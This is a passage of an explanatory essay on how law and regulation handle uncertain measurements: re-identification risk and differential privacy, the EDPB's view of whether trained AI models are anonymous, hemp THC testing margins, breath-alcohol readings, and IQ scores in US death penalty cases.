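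In 2016 a British tribunal ordered Queen Mary University of London to release patient data from PACE, a disputed trial of treatments for chronic fatigue syndrome. The university feared that hostile activists would identify participants. A majority of the tribunal thought this was a remote possibility because an activist would also have needed someone to leak confidential health service records.

Whether a court treats data as anonymous can depend on how much skill it assumes a person trying to identify someone would have. In 2006 the Illinois Supreme Court considered a newspaper's request for cancer registry entries showing the type of cancer, the ZIP code and the date of diagnosis. The state's expert, the computer scientist Latanya Sweeney, had compared such entries with publicly available records and correctly named 18 of 20 patients. The court ordered the release anyway, because nothing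 showed that members of the public could do what Sweeney had done. The CJEU was stricter in 2024 when, according to the EDPB, it held that whether someone could be identified from an EU press release depended on what investigative journalists could discover, since the release was written for journalists.

### How many people are unique

Sweeney had calculated in 2000 that 87% of Americans were probably unique on three details, namely date of birth, sex and five-digit ZIP code. The figure seems astonishing until one counts the combinations. With 365 birthdays, about 80 birth years and two sexes there are some 58,400. If m is the number of combinations and n the number of people in the ZIP code, and everyone is spread evenly, the chance that a given person shares theirs with nobody is

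(1 − 1/m)^(n − 1)

In a ZIP code of 10,000 people, 84% would be unique on date of birth and sex, and in one of 50,000, about 42% would be. Philippe Golle repeated the national estimate in 2006 with newer census data and got 63%. The same arithmetic shows why safe harbor helps. With only year of birth and sex, there are 160 combinations, so in an area of at least 20,000 people an average of 125 or more share each one. The health department's guidance cites an estimate that 0.04% of Americans are unique on those details.

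Blurring details does not reliably keep people anonymous in richer data. Yves-Alexandre de Montjoye and colleagues (2013) studied 15 months of phone location records for 1.5 million people and found that four points, each an approximate place and an hour, were enough to single out 95% of them. Luc Rocher and colleagues (2019) used a statistical model to estimate that 15 demographic details would correctly identify 99.98% of Americans in any dataset.

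### What happened when people tried

Researchers who try to identify real people report much more uneven results. Sweeney's most famous attempt was to find the records of William Weld, then governor of Massachusetts, in hospital data that the state had released about its employees without names. She bought the voter list for Cambridge, where Weld lived, for $20. Six people on it shared his birth date, three of them were men, and only one lived in his ZIP code. Daniel Barth-Jones later objected that the list covered little more than half of the city's residents, so an unregistered man in the same ZIP code could also have matched. Press coverage of Weld's collapse and hospital stay helped to confirm the identification, but most patients receive no such coverage.

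In 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov tried to identify people in a file of film ratings by about 500,000 Netflix subscribers. They calculated that 99% of the records could be singled out by someone who knew eight of a subscriber's ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and the dates to within two weeks. They then compared the file with public reviews by a few dozen users of the film site IMDb and found two of those users in it.

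Peter Kwok and Deborah Lafky (2011) tested safe harbor for the US government by trying to match 15,000 hospital records prepared under the rule with commercial marketing data. The set of possible matches narrowed in stages.

| Step | Records left | Share of previous step |
|---|---|---|
| Released under safe harbor | 15,000 | |
| Unique in the file | 216 | 1.4% |
| Apparent match in the commercial data | 28 | 13% |
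| Match correct | 2 | 7% |

Kwok and Lafky re-identified 2 of 15,000 records, or 0.013%. In the same year, El Emam and colleagues reviewed 14 published attacks and found that on average 26% of the records had been re-identified. Only two of the 14 attacks, including Kwok and Lafky's, targeted data de-identified to a recognised standard.

Poorly prepared data are far easier to re-identify. In 2013 Sweeney paid $50 for Washington State's hospital file, which had not been de-identified by the safe harbor method. She found 81 accounts of people taken to hospital in 2011 newspaper stories and matched 35 of them to a record in the file. Researchers at the University of Melbourne found records that matched seven prominent people, including members of parliament, in billing data on 2.9 million patients that the Australian government published in 2016.

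### Why the two kinds of study disagree

Studies of uniqueness assume that the attacker has an accurate list of the whole population with the same details on it. Kwok and Lafky had to work with the list they could buy, and lost 87% of the unique records at that step. Most of the remaining matches were wrong because the true patient was missing from the list and somebody similar was on it.

Wrong matches also limit what an attacker gains if the attacker cannot tell them from the right ones. Kwok and Lafky could check their 28 matches, but an outsider could not have known which two were right. The EDPB's draft concludes that no one is identified in a similar case, where someone infers employees' salaries, gets one right and cannot tell which. The Netflix attack was more dangerous because its scoring method also showed how far the best match stood out from the second-best.

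Uniqueness is therefore close to an upper bound on the risk, while a failed re-identification attempt is closer to a lower bound, because it shows only what one team managed with the data and tools available that year. That lower bound rises as marketing lists grow and breaches add new material, and published data cannot be recalled. The EDPB expects AI agents to cut the time needed to run re-identification techniques and gather scattered public information, and advises holders to reassess their data periodically. Kwok and Lafky's 0.013% is the best evidence that the HIPAA list worked in 2011, but it is weak evidence of the risk from a detailed file in 2026.

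### Differential privacy

Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a different kind of guarantee in 2006, one that doesn't require anyone to guess what the attacker knows. A method of publishing statistics is differentially private if adding or removing one person's record barely changes the probability of any result. If D and D′ are datasets that differ in one person's record, M is the method and S is any set of possible results, then

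Pr[M(D) in S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) in S]

The Greek letter ε (epsilon) is the privacy-loss budget, and a smaller value means stronger protection.

For example, each person in a survey about drug use might secretly toss a coin. On heads they answer truthfully. On tails they toss again, and say yes for heads and no for tails. A drug user says yes three quarters of the time and anyone else one quarter of the time, so a yes is at most three times as probable from a user. Here e^ε is 3 and ε is about 1.1. No single answer proves that a respondent uses drugs, but the researcher can still estimate the share who do. If 40% say yes, the estimated share is 30%, because the expected share of yes answers is 25% plus half the true share.

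The quantity e^ε caps the likelihood ratio. By Bayes' rule, an attacker's odds that you are in the data can rise by at most that factor, whatever else the attacker knows.

| ε | Largest likelihood ratio | A 1% suspicion rises to at most | A 50% suspicion rises to at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% | 52.5% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% | 73% |
| 5 | 148 | 60% | 99.3% |

Differential privacy makes published counts less accurate. The standard method for publishing a count adds random noise that averages about 1 in size at ε = 1 and about 10 at ε = 0.1. An error of 10 is trivial in a count for a state but serious in one for a village. The ε values also add up, so publishing ten counts about the same people at ε = 1 can bring the total to 10. The guarantee covers only what your own record reveals, so a study showing that smokers get cancer still changes what an insurer believes about every smoker,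 including those who never took part.

The EDPB's test for inference uses essentially the same comparison as differential privacy. One way to show that an inference depends on a person's record is to regenerate the anonymised data without that record and see whether the inference still works. However, neither the GDPR nor HIPAA sets a value of ε.

### The 2020 census

Federal law forbids the US Census Bureau to publish figures from which anyone could identify an individual's answers. Bureau staff used the published 2010 tables to reconstruct a record for every resident, matched the records with commercial data, and confirmed the identities of 52 million people, or 17% of the population. The Bureau concluded that its old methods no longer met this requirement and adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. It kept state population totals exact and added noise to figures for smaller areas.

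The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that the Census Bureau's reconstruction experiment had no control group. People in a small area often share an age and sex, so guesses will match someone by chance. In their simulation, chance would account for most of the matches the Bureau had reported between its reconstructed records and the real ones. This is a strong objection to the reported match rate, but weaker evidence that the old tables were safe for people with rare combinations of age and sex.

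Alabama sued in March 2021, arguing that the noise would deny it the accurate figures it needed to draw voting districts. In June a three-judge federal panel refused to block the method, largely because the Bureau had not yet released the data and the harm was speculative. Alabama dropped the case that September, so the panel never ruled on whether the law allows the noise. Republican groups in Florida filed a new challenge in September 2025.

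The Bureau had meanwhile loosened the protection. After users complained about accuracy, it raised the total privacy budget for the redistricting data from 12.2 in its spring trial version to 19.61, of which 17.14 covered data about people. In the worst case, an ε of 17.14 allows a likelihood ratio of about 28 million, as strong as many DNA matches. The Bureau's defenders answer that the worst case assumes an attacker who knows almost everything, and that realistic attacks do much less well. That is a fair answer, but it depends on assumptions about the attacker, which differential privacy was supposed to make unnecessary.

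### When an AI model is anonymous

Language models are trained on text that may include personal data, and regulators disagreed about whether a trained model still contains any. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection authority argued that it doesn't, because the model stores numerical patterns rather than records. Earlier experiments had given reason to qualify that claim. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues (2021) generated text with OpenAI's GPT-2, examined the 1,800 samples that seemed most likely to repeat training text, and found that 604 did. Some of these contained names and contact details.

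In December 2024, at the request of Ireland's regulator, the EDPB adopted an opinion that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous. For the model to count as anonymous, its developer must show that there is only an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract training data about a person from it, or that ordinary queries would produce such data, whether or not the user meant to obtain it. Both assessments must take into account all the means reasonably likely to be used. Under the opinion, regulators should look at how the developer filtered the training data, whether it used methods such as differential privacy, and how well the model withstood known attacks.

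The opinion accepts that the GDPR does not apply to the later use of a truly anonymous model, even if the developer trained it on personal data unlawfully. If the model is not anonymous, the original breach may affect everyone who deploys it.

The July 2026 draft on anonymisation continues this approach and treats a model as a kind of aggregated data. Under the draft, a model would fail the inference test if prompts can extract specific and meaningful information about a particular person. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), a draft adopted the same day, suggests that developers anonymise or pseudonymise scraped data before training where feasible.

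Neither draft specifies how many failed attacks are enough. If a tester makes 1,000 independent attempts to extract personal data and none succeeds, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is about 0.3%. At that rate, a million similar prompts would produce about 3,000 disclosures.

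## THC and alcohol limits read from imperfect instruments

The error in a chemical measurement is easier to estimate than the anonymity of a dataset, which depends on guesses about what other people know and might try. A laboratory can test the same sample many times and calculate the likely error from the spread of the readings. Courts and regulators still have to decide how to treat a reading close to the limit.

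Laboratories usually report a reading with a margin, such as 0.35% ± 0.06%. The margin is normally twice the standard uncertainty (the typical size of the error), so ranges calculated this way contain the true value about 95% of the time.

### Three rules for a reading near the limit

Metrology, the science of measurement, has three standard decision rules for such readings. Under simple acceptance, an inspector compares the reading with the limit and ignores the uncertainty. The other two add a margin to the limit, called a guard band. A band above the limit favours the person being tested, who fails only if the reading exceeds the limit by more than the band. A band below the limit favours the public, because an item passes only if its reading is under the limit by at least the width of the band.

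The table applies each rule to the 0.3% THC limit for hemp, assuming a guard band of 0.06 percentage points and errors that follow a bell curve with a standard uncertainty of 0.03 percentage points.

| Decision rule | Highest reading that passes | Chance that a lawful crop at 0.27% fails | Chance that an unlawful crop at 0.33% passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple acceptance | 0.30% | 16% | 16% |
| Guard band favouring the grower | 0.36% | 0.1% | 84% |
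| Guard band favouring the public | 0.24% | 84% | 0.1% |

A guard band in the grower's favour controls false positives, and one in the public's favour controls false negatives. Simple acceptance targets neither and splits the errors evenly. Each guard band reduces one kind of error but increases the other, and only a better instrument reduces both. If the laboratory were three times as precise and the band shrank to match, the grower's rule would pass the 0.33% crop 16% of the time instead of 84%, and would still almost never fail the 0.27% crop.

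A 2012 guide from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology, which writes the international reference texts on measurement uncertainty, illustrates the second rule with speeding tickets. If a radar gun has a standard uncertainty of 2% and the police want to be 99.9% sure that a driver broke a limit of 100 km/h, they should issue tickets only for readings of about 107 km/h or more.

### The hemp definition

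The federal hemp regulation applies a guard band in the grower's favour, as wide as the laboratory's measurement uncertainty. Under eCFR's *Definitions*, a crop has an "acceptable hemp THC level" if applying the uncertainty to the reading "produces a distribution or range that includes 0.3 percent or less", so a reading of 0.35% ± 0.06% passes. In issuing the final rule, the US Department of Agriculture (USDA, 2021) noted that the same reading with an uncertainty of ±0.02% fails.

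USDA wanted a high degree of certainty that the THC level was above 0.3% because growers whose crop fails the test will probably lose most of what they invested. By November 2020, growers in the twenty states and nine tribes that had reported under the new programme had planted 6,166 acres and disposed of 730 of them, about 12%.

The formula for when to act on uncertain evidence shows how strong this preference is. A crop fails only if its reading is more than two standard uncertainties above the limit. If the regulator knows nothing else about the crop, the true level is then at least 97.7% likely to be too high. Requiring that much certainty makes sense if destroying a lawful crop is about 40 times as bad as letting an unlawful one through, which is a defensible ratio for a crop barely over the limit.

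The guard band applies only to compliance with the hemp programme. USDA did not change the definitions of hemp and marijuana in federal criminal law, and the regulation still defines marijuana to include all cannabis that "tests as having" more than 0.3% THC. Read literally, these definitions let a prosecutor treat a crop measured at 0.35% ± 0.06% THC as marijuana even though it passes as hemp under the USDA programme.

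Regulators use a second, higher cutoff to decide whether the grower is at fault. A grower who made reasonable efforts does not commit a negligent violation unless the crop exceeds 1.0% THC. A grower with three negligent violations in five years is banned from growing hemp for five years. The 2019 version of the rule set this cutoff at 0.5%. USDA doubled it because careful growers with certified seed could still produce a crop above the limit.

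### An incentive to be imprecise

The guard band is as wide as the laboratory's stated uncertainty, so a less precise laboratory passes more crops. The next table is for a crop whose true THC level is 0.34%, slightly over the limit, assuming each laboratory states its uncertainty honestly.

| Stated uncertainty | Highest reading that passes | Chance that the crop passes |
|---|---|---|
| ±0.02 | 0.32% | 2% |
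| ±0.04 | 0.34% | 50% |
| ±0.06 | 0.36% | 75% |
| ±0.10 | 0.40% | 88% |

A dishonest laboratory can raise the pass rate further by overstating its uncertainty. If its true uncertainty is ±0.02 but it claims ±0.10, the crop at 0.34% passes almost every time.

USDA considered setting a maximum for the uncertainty a laboratory can report but decided against it, because it had no data to base the number on and feared that laboratories would adopt the maximum as their own figure instead of trying to improve. It asked states and tribes to watch the reported figures for signs of "lab shopping". That fear about a maximum is reasonable, but under the rule a larger stated uncertainty already makes it easier for a crop to pass, and without a maximum the rule doesn't limit this advantage. At a laboratory that reports ±0.10, a crop passes on a reading of 0.40%.

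USDA could have fixed the guard band at, for example, 0.06 percentage points for everyone. A laboratory would then gain nothing by overstating its uncertainty, and the grower with the 0.34% crop would do best at the most precise laboratory. Growers with crops above 0.36% would still prefer an imprecise one. Outside checks on laboratories would also help, but USDA chose not to require accreditation under ISO 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories. Too few laboratories were available, and accreditation costs $5,000 to $10,000 initially and $3,000 to $8,000 a year afterwards.

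### The plants nobody tested

The stated uncertainty covers the laboratory's work on the material it receives, but not the chance that the inspector cut unusual plants. Vote Hemp (2020), an industry advocacy group, objected to this in its comments on the 2019 rule. It quoted the metrology guides USDA had relied on, which say that sampling is often the larger source of error.

Suppose THC varies from plant to plant with a standard deviation of 0.05 points, and the inspector takes one plant. Combining this with a laboratory standard uncertainty of 0.03 gives √(0.05² + 0.03²), or about 0.058. Under the ±0.06 rule, a lot that averages exactly 0.30% would fail about 15% of the time, compared with about 2% if laboratory uncertainty were the only source of error. The rule therefore protects the grower much less than it appears to. Vote Hemp's members would gain from a wider range, but the statistical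 point is correct.

The 2019 rule's sampling standard called for 95% confidence that at most 1% of a lot's plants were over the acceptable level. To meet it, an inspector would need to test 299 randomly chosen plants one by one and find none over. If exactly 1% of the plants in a large lot are over, a random sample of n plants misses all of them with probability 0.99^n, which first drops below 5% at n = 299. According to Vote Hemp, USDA's sampling guidelines asked for one plant from a lot of up to an acre, which may hold from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands of plants. Laboratories also grind the cuttings together, so the test measures an average and cannot show what share of the plants is over.

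The 2021 rule kept this standard as the default and added an alternative. eCFR's *Domestic Hemp Production Program* (2021) lets a state or tribe propose a method with "the potential to ensure", at 95% confidence, that its hemp will not test above the acceptable level. The method can consider certified seed or a grower's record, so officials need not visit every lot. States had complained that most hemp in a region ripens at once and that a few inspectors could not sample all of it in time. Hemp for fibre and grain also tends to have less THC than hemp grown for cannabinoids, the group of compounds that includes THC. Growers licensed directly by USDA must still meet the original standard, according to the text CDFA reprinted.

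USDA also doubled the time allowed between sampling and harvest, from 15 days to 30. THC generally rises while the plant is in the field, so a crop can pass at 0.29% and be over the limit when the grower cuts it.

### What Congress changed in November 2025

The 2018 statute limited only delta-9 THC, the main intoxicating form. Raw cannabis flower contains most of its potential THC as THCA, which heat converts, and sellers used the gap. A flower with 0.2% delta-9 THC and 20% THCA met the words of the statute, although smoking it turns the THCA into THC. The regulation for growers had always counted both, using the formula

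total THC = THC + 0.877 × THCA

The factor reflects the weight that THCA loses when it converts. This flower has a total of 0.2 + 17.5, or about 17.7%.

Congress wrote total THC into the statutory definition of hemp in November 2025. Congressional Research Service's *Changes to the Statutory Definition of Hemp and Implications for Agricultural Policy* (2026) explains that most of the new definition was due to take effect in November 2026, but a later law moved the date to 11 December. The new definition keeps the 0.3% figure and should make little difference to the field test, because growers already had to meet the total THC limit.

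The bigger change is for shops. Each container of a finished product can now hold no more than 0.4 milligrams of THC and any cannabinoids that act like it, combined. Reed (2026), in *THC ban takes effect in days*, calculates that a gummy with 5 milligrams of THC has nearly 13 times that amount. Under the old limit by weight, a 5-gram gummy could hold up to 15 milligrams of delta-9 THC.

The new cap has no decision rule for measurement uncertainty. If a laboratory measures 0.42 ± 0.05 milligrams, the definition does not specify whether the product passes, and USDA's uncertainty range applies only to crops. Texas DSHS's *Consumable Hemp Products* (2026), the state health department's rules for shop products, uses the same kind of range, but for the 0.3% limit. The quantity to be measured is also unsettled. Congress gave the Food and Drug Administration 90 days to list the cannabinoids with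 effects similar to THC's, but the agency had not published the list by late September 2026, so a laboratory may not know which compounds to add up.

A Senate bill introduced on 17 November would raise the THC limit for hemp from 0.3% to 1% but leave the treatment of uncertainty unchanged.

### Breath tests and confidence intervals

A breath test raises the same question, and a person's liberty is at stake. Most American states set the limit for drivers at 0.08, measured in grams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood or per 210 litres of breath. Suppose a machine reads 0.084 with a standard uncertainty of 0.004. The 95% range is 0.076 to 0.092, and if the court knows nothing else, there is about an 84% probability that the true figure is over the limit. A juror who hears only the reading has no reason to suspect this uncertainty.

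In *Order Suppressing Defendant's Breath-Alcohol Measurements* (2010), a three-judge panel of the King County District Court in Washington State excluded breath-alcohol readings reported without their uncertainty. The cases concerned two drivers, Leslie Fausto and Brett Ballow. After a five-day hearing with four experts, including the state toxicologist, the judges held that the prosecution must present every breath result with a confidence interval, which the jury would consider in reaching its decision. They did not change the legal limit or the standard of proof, and they set no minimum distance between the reading and 0.08.

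The requirement did not last. In *State of Washington v. King County District Court West Division* (Judge Appelwick, 2013), the Court of Appeals held that a breath result can be admissible without a statement of uncertainty. Drivers could raise the uncertainty before the jury themselves. The objection to this ruling is that the state's toxicology laboratory already calculates the interval, so the prosecution could include it with almost no extra work, while a driver without a well-prepared lawyer may never learn that it exists.

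Washington does require the readings to agree with one another. The machine measures two breaths by two methods, and each of the four results must fall within 10% of their mean. If the mean is 0.083, the results must lie between about 0.075 and 0.091. In *State v. Keller* (2024), which Washington Courts publishes, the state's Supreme Court held that the prosecution must still prove this agreement but that the machine need not do the arithmetic. The check catches random scatter. It cannot catch a machine that reads 5% too high every time, since all four results would be wrong together. (Repeated IQ scores from one person in death penalty cases raise a related problem.)

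### The British margin

Prosecutors can also apply a guard band without a change to the law. The limit in England and Wales is 35 micrograms of alcohol per 100 millilitres of breath, but since the 1980s the police have generally not charged drivers with less than 40. By law, only the lower of two readings counts. A driver truly at 35 would therefore face a charge only if the machine read at least 14% too high both times. For blood samples, laboratories subtract 6 milligrams from results up to 100 and 6% from higher ones before comparing them with the limit of 80.

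This margin is the same for every machine, so nobody gains from an imprecise one. Drivers at 36 to 39 micrograms are not prosecuted, including many who are certainly over the limit, though they have still broken the law. The margin is a charging policy, whereas the hemp grower's margin is part of the regulation and gives the grower a right to pass.

### When the reading is the offence

Legislators can also remove part of the uncertainty by changing what the prosecution has to prove. Breath machines originally estimated blood alcohol using a fixed ratio of 2,100 to 1 between the concentrations in blood and breath. The true ratio varies from person to person and from hour to hour. If a driver's ratio is 1,750 to 1, a breath result of 0.08 corresponds to a blood level of about 0.067, and defence lawyers used to call experts to testify to this.

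California ended that argument in 1990 by defining the offence in terms of either blood or breath. In *People v. Vangelder* (2013), the defence called a physiologist to testify that breath picks up and loses alcohol on its way through the airways, so no machine reliably measures the air deep in the lungs. The California Supreme Court held that the trial judge had rightly excluded this testimony because the legislature had already decided that approved machines are reliable enough, and a jury could not reconsider that decision. Drivers may still argue that their particular machine was faulty or badly calibrated, or that the officer misused it.

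The redefinition eliminates the blood-to-breath conversion but not the machine's own error. A person with a true breath level of 0.078 can get a reading of 0.081 and still be innocent under a law that forbids a breath level of 0.08. Only a law that forbids the reading itself would make the error legally irrelevant, and some people would be convicted under it because of random noise in an instrument. In 1978, Nebraska's Supreme Court took the opposite approach and imposed a guard band, holding that a result must clear the limit even after allowing for the test's error.

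California also has an older offence, driving under the influence, which requires the prosecution to prove impairment. For this offence, a result of 0.08 creates only a rebuttable presumption that the driver was impaired. In *People v. McNeal* (2009), the court allowed drivers facing this charge to present evidence about varying blood-to-breath ratios, because the presumption is based on blood alcohol. A driver charged with both offences can therefore use this evidence against the impairment charge but not the other, even though both rely on the same breath test.

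## IQ cutoffs and repeated test scores in death penalty cases

An IQ test is a much less direct measurement than a breath test, and in a death penalty case a few points can decide whether a state may execute someone. In *Atkins v. Virginia* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the Eighth Amendment's ban on cruel and unusual punishment forbids executing a person with intellectual disability. It reasoned that such people are less to blame for their crimes and that the threat of execution does less to deter them. They are also more likely to confess falsely and less able to help their lawyers, which raises the risk of a wrongful execution.

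The Court left states to decide who qualifies. Most follow the clinical definition, which requires significantly below-average intellectual functioning and serious difficulty with everyday skills (called adaptive deficits), both beginning before adulthood. Courts measure intellectual functioning mainly with IQ tests. Test designers scale scores so that the average is 100 and the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary, is about 15. A score of 70 is two standard deviations below average, and about 2% of people score that low. Many states wrote 70 into their definitions.

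### A score is a range

Freddie Lee Hall, whom Florida sentenced to death for a 1978 murder, took nine IQ tests over 40 years. The state court excluded the two scores below 70 for evidentiary reasons, leaving seven between 71 and 80. Florida's highest court interpreted state law to end the inquiry at those scores, so Hall's school records and testimony from his family and doctors could not help him.

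In *Hall v. Florida* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 to strike down Florida's rule that a defendant with an IQ score above 70 could not present other evidence of intellectual disability. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote for the majority that "intellectual disability is a condition, not a number." Every IQ test has a standard error of measurement, the typical size of the random error in one person's score. Clinicians read a score of 71 as a range of about 66 to 76, at 95% confidence. A state may keep 70 as its cutoff, but if the error range around a score reaches 70, the state must let the defendant present other evidence, including evidence of adaptive deficits.

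The Court also relied on a count of state laws. It found that at most nine states had a strict IQ cutoff of 70, and it counted the states without a death penalty on Hall's side. Justice Samuel Alito, dissenting, left those states out and found that twelve states required courts to consider measurement error, ten did not, and nine had taken no clear position. His count is a fairer guide to how states handle test error, since a state without a death penalty has no reason to decide the question.

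Alito also objected that the majority used a margin of five points for every test, although the standard error of Hall's latest test was only 2.16. A fixed margin, like the British one for drivers, at least does not give a defendant more leeway for taking a less precise test. But the majority referred both to a score of 75 and to each test's own margin of error, and did not specify a confidence level for the range.

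Alito's most serious objection concerned the burden of proof. A state may require the defendant to prove intellectual disability by a preponderance of the evidence, that is, to show it is more than 50% likely. Alito calculated that someone who scores 72 on a test with a standard error of 2 has only about a 17% chance of having a true IQ of 70 or below. At a score of 74, the chance is about 2.5%. Kaye and Stern's warning about reading confidence intervals this way applies, but his figures are reasonable as rough estimates.

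Under *Hall*, a defendant whose error range reaches 70 wins only the chance to present more evidence. Justifying that takes a much lower probability than deciding the case in the defendant's favor would, so the objection isn't decisive. By the cost formula, a 17% chance is enough if executing a person with intellectual disability is more than about five times as bad as holding an unnecessary hearing. At 2.5%, it has to be 39 times as bad, which is still easy to accept.

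### Moore v. Texas

Three years later, the U.S. Supreme Court ruled in *Moore v. Texas* (2017) that courts could not disregard the lower part of an IQ score's range because other factors might have depressed the score. Bobby James Moore had killed a store clerk in 1980. Texas's highest criminal court rejected five of his seven IQ scores as unreliable and relied on the other two, 78 and 74. The 74 had a range of 69 to 79. The Texas court dismissed the lower part of that range, reasoning that Moore's true IQ was probably higher because he had a history of school failure and had seemed depressed when he took the test on death row.

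The Supreme Court held that other sources of error cannot narrow the test's own error range. Because that range went down to 69, the Texas court had to go on to consider Moore's adaptive functioning.

The justices also restricted how courts may conduct the further inquiry that follows a borderline score. Texas judges had used seven questions they wrote themselves, such as whether the prisoner's family and friends had thought him disabled. They also stressed that Moore had mowed lawns and played pool for money, although at 13 he had not understood the days of the week or the seasons. Clinicians look at what a person cannot do, and the majority held that unrelated strengths do not cancel serious deficits. Even the three dissenting justices rejected the seven questions. Sending borderline scores to a further inquiry protects people only if the inquiry uses better evidence than a judge's idea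 of how a disabled person behaves.

Neither *Hall* nor *Moore* settled how to combine several scores. A lower Texas court had averaged six of Moore's scores and got 70.66, but the Supreme Court did not say whether averaging was right. In *Hall*, the Court called the joint analysis of several scores "a complicated endeavor."

### Joseph Smith's five scores

Joseph Smith killed Durk Van Dam during a robbery in Alabama in 1997. To avoid execution in Alabama on the ground of intellectual disability, a prisoner must prove by a preponderance of the evidence that he has an IQ of 70 or below and significant adaptive deficits, both of which appeared before he turned 18. Smith had scored 75 and 74 at school and 72 before his sentencing in 1998. Experts for each side tested him again for a later hearing in federal court. His own expert's test gave 78, with a 95% range of 72 to 83, and the state's gave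 74, with a range of 70 to 79.

The state's expert thought Smith's true ability was in the low average range and noted that he understood sentences at an 11th-grade level. Smith's experts considered his scores together with his poor schoolwork and other tests of his thinking, and concluded that he met the definition of intellectual disability. The trial judge called it a close case and found that Smith's scores were not consistently high enough to discard the 72 as an outlier or ignore the error ranges. The judge therefore considered evidence about Smith's daily life, including his failure to keep a bank account and his trouble buying groceries, and in 2021 ruled that he was intellectually disabled.

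In *Smith v. Commissioner, Alabama Department of Corrections* (2023), the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Alabama, upheld the ruling. It reasoned that Smith's lowest score, 72, had a standard error of 3, so his IQ could be as low as 69. Under *Hall* and *Moore*, that is a reason to hear more evidence. But the court said that Smith "needed to prove only that the lower end of his standard-error range" was 70 or less, which treated a reason to hear more evidence as proof of low intellectual functioning.

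A rule based on the lowest score also becomes easier to satisfy with every extra test. Suppose a man's true IQ is 78 and each test has a standard error of 3. Any score of 73 or below then brings the bottom of the range to 70 or lower. He has about a 5% chance of such a score on one test, 22% on at least one of five, and 39% on at least one of ten. A rule based only on the highest score, one of several options Alabama later suggested, would instead become harder to satisfy with every extra test. Someone with a true IQ of 67 has about a 16% chance of scoring above 70 on one test and a 58% chance on at least one of five.

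In November 2024, the U.S. Supreme Court (2024) set the decision aside because it could not tell whether the Eleventh Circuit had relied on the bottom of the lowest score's range or on all the evidence. Ten days later, the Eleventh Circuit said it had used a "holistic approach". It rejected any rule based on the lowest score alone and upheld the finding because the trial judge had considered all five scores together with the expert testimony.

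Alabama appealed again, objecting that the lower courts had required Smith to prove only that his IQ "could be" 70 (U.S. Supreme Court, 2025). The justices instead took up a question from the federal government about whether and how courts may consider the cumulative effect of several IQ scores. They heard argument in December 2025.

### The dismissal and Sotomayor's reasons

On 21 May 2026 the justices dismissed the case as "improvidently granted", meaning they should not have agreed to hear it. The vote was 5 to 4, according to *Hamm v. Smith Explained*, a guide by The Arc, a disability rights organisation. The dismissal left in place the ruling that Alabama may not execute Smith. The question about multiple scores remains open (Congressional Research Service, 2026).

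The U.S. Supreme Court's majority gave no reasons in *Hamm v. Smith* (2026), but Justice Sonia Sotomayor explained hers in a separate opinion that only Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson joined. Smith, Alabama and the federal government all agreed that the Constitution prescribes no single method for assessing multiple IQ scores. No expert at the hearing, including Alabama's, had combined the scores with a formula, and the state had never told the trial judge that the law required a formula. The Supreme Court would therefore have had to choose among statistical methods without testimony about any of them or a lower court's opinion to review.

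Sotomayor also saw little need for a rule. Lower courts had not split over the issue, and Smith's lawyers had found only 43 cases in the 12 years since *Hall* in which courts had evaluated multiple scores. Alito, dissenting again, cited 56, using a broader count from the same list. Her argument is strong on the procedure but weaker as a reason to think that lower courts need no help, because one appeals court had given two different explanations in this same case within 18 months.

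### Three ways to combine the scores

Alito would have told courts that they may use any reasonable method, and he described three from the psychological literature. Chief Justice John Roberts and Justices Clarence Thomas and Neil Gorsuch joined that part of his opinion. Only Thomas joined the part in which Alito concluded that the lower courts had analysed Smith's scores wrongly.

The most rigorous of the three approaches is a composite score, which combines all the results into one score with its own error range. The best argument for it is that it gives a more precise estimate than any single test. To calculate it, an expert needs statistics about the tests, such as how closely their results agree across the population.

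Psychologists do not simply take the average. Smith's average is 74.6, but few people do so badly on five different tests, so an average of 74.6 across five is rarer than a single score of 74.6. The composite corrects for this. His scores fall short of 100 by 25, 26, 28, 22 and 26 points, or 127 in total. If n is the number of tests and r is the correlation between them, which is 1 when they rank people identically, then

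composite = 100 − 127 / √(n + n(n − 1)r)

With five tests correlated at 0.9, the square root is about 4.8 and the composite is about 73.5, which is further from 100 and closer to 70 than the average of the five scores.

The composite's error range depends on what counts as error. If each test has a standard error of 3, the 95% range is about 71 to 76, which excludes 70. But tests correlated at 0.9 also differ in what they measure, with one perhaps relying more on vocabulary and another on puzzles. An expert who also counts those differences as error would get a range of about 69 to 78. Under Alito's approach, a court may reject the claim unless the range reaches 70, so the choice of range could decide whether Smith's claim survives.

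Alito's second method is to use the median, the middle score when the scores are ranked, which for Smith is 74. Finding it requires no statistics about the tests, and one outlying score hardly affects it. If Smith had scored 60 instead of 72, his median would still be 74. Psychologists consider the median reasonable when the 95% ranges of all the scores overlap, as Smith's do. Kevin McGrew, an intelligence researcher, wrote in 2012 that nobody should use the simple average, that the median would be better, and that a composite would be better still. Alito would let a court reject a claim whenever the median exceeds 70, apparently with no margin for error. A claim could then fail on a median of 71, which is hard to reconcile with *Hall*.

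Alito's third method is clustering, in which an expert judges where the scores centre without using a formula. Smith's scores range from 72 to 78, so an expert could say that they cluster in the mid-70s. The best argument for this method is that an experienced psychologist can account for differences in test quality when the data needed to calculate a composite score are missing. Its weakness is that two psychologists can disagree about the same scores.

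Alito also argued that the higher scores deserve more weight because anxiety, lack of sleep or deliberate failure can lower a score, while nothing makes people score above their ability. But *Hall* listed practice from earlier tests and lucky guessing among the causes of error, and both can raise a score.

Sotomayor gave this as an example of a question for experts. The American Association on Intellectual and Developmental Disabilities had told the Court that when several scores are all far below 100, the true score is probably even lower. As the calculation shows, that is correct for a composite. But Alito defined the true score as the average a person would get over endless repeated tests. By that definition, the true score is probably slightly closer to 100 than the observed average, because very low scores are partly due to bad luck.

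### Errors that repeat

The case for combining scores depends on the errors on different tests being independent, so that they tend to cancel out. If they are independent, the standard error of Smith's average is 3/√5, or about 1.3, and the 95% range is about 72 to 77.

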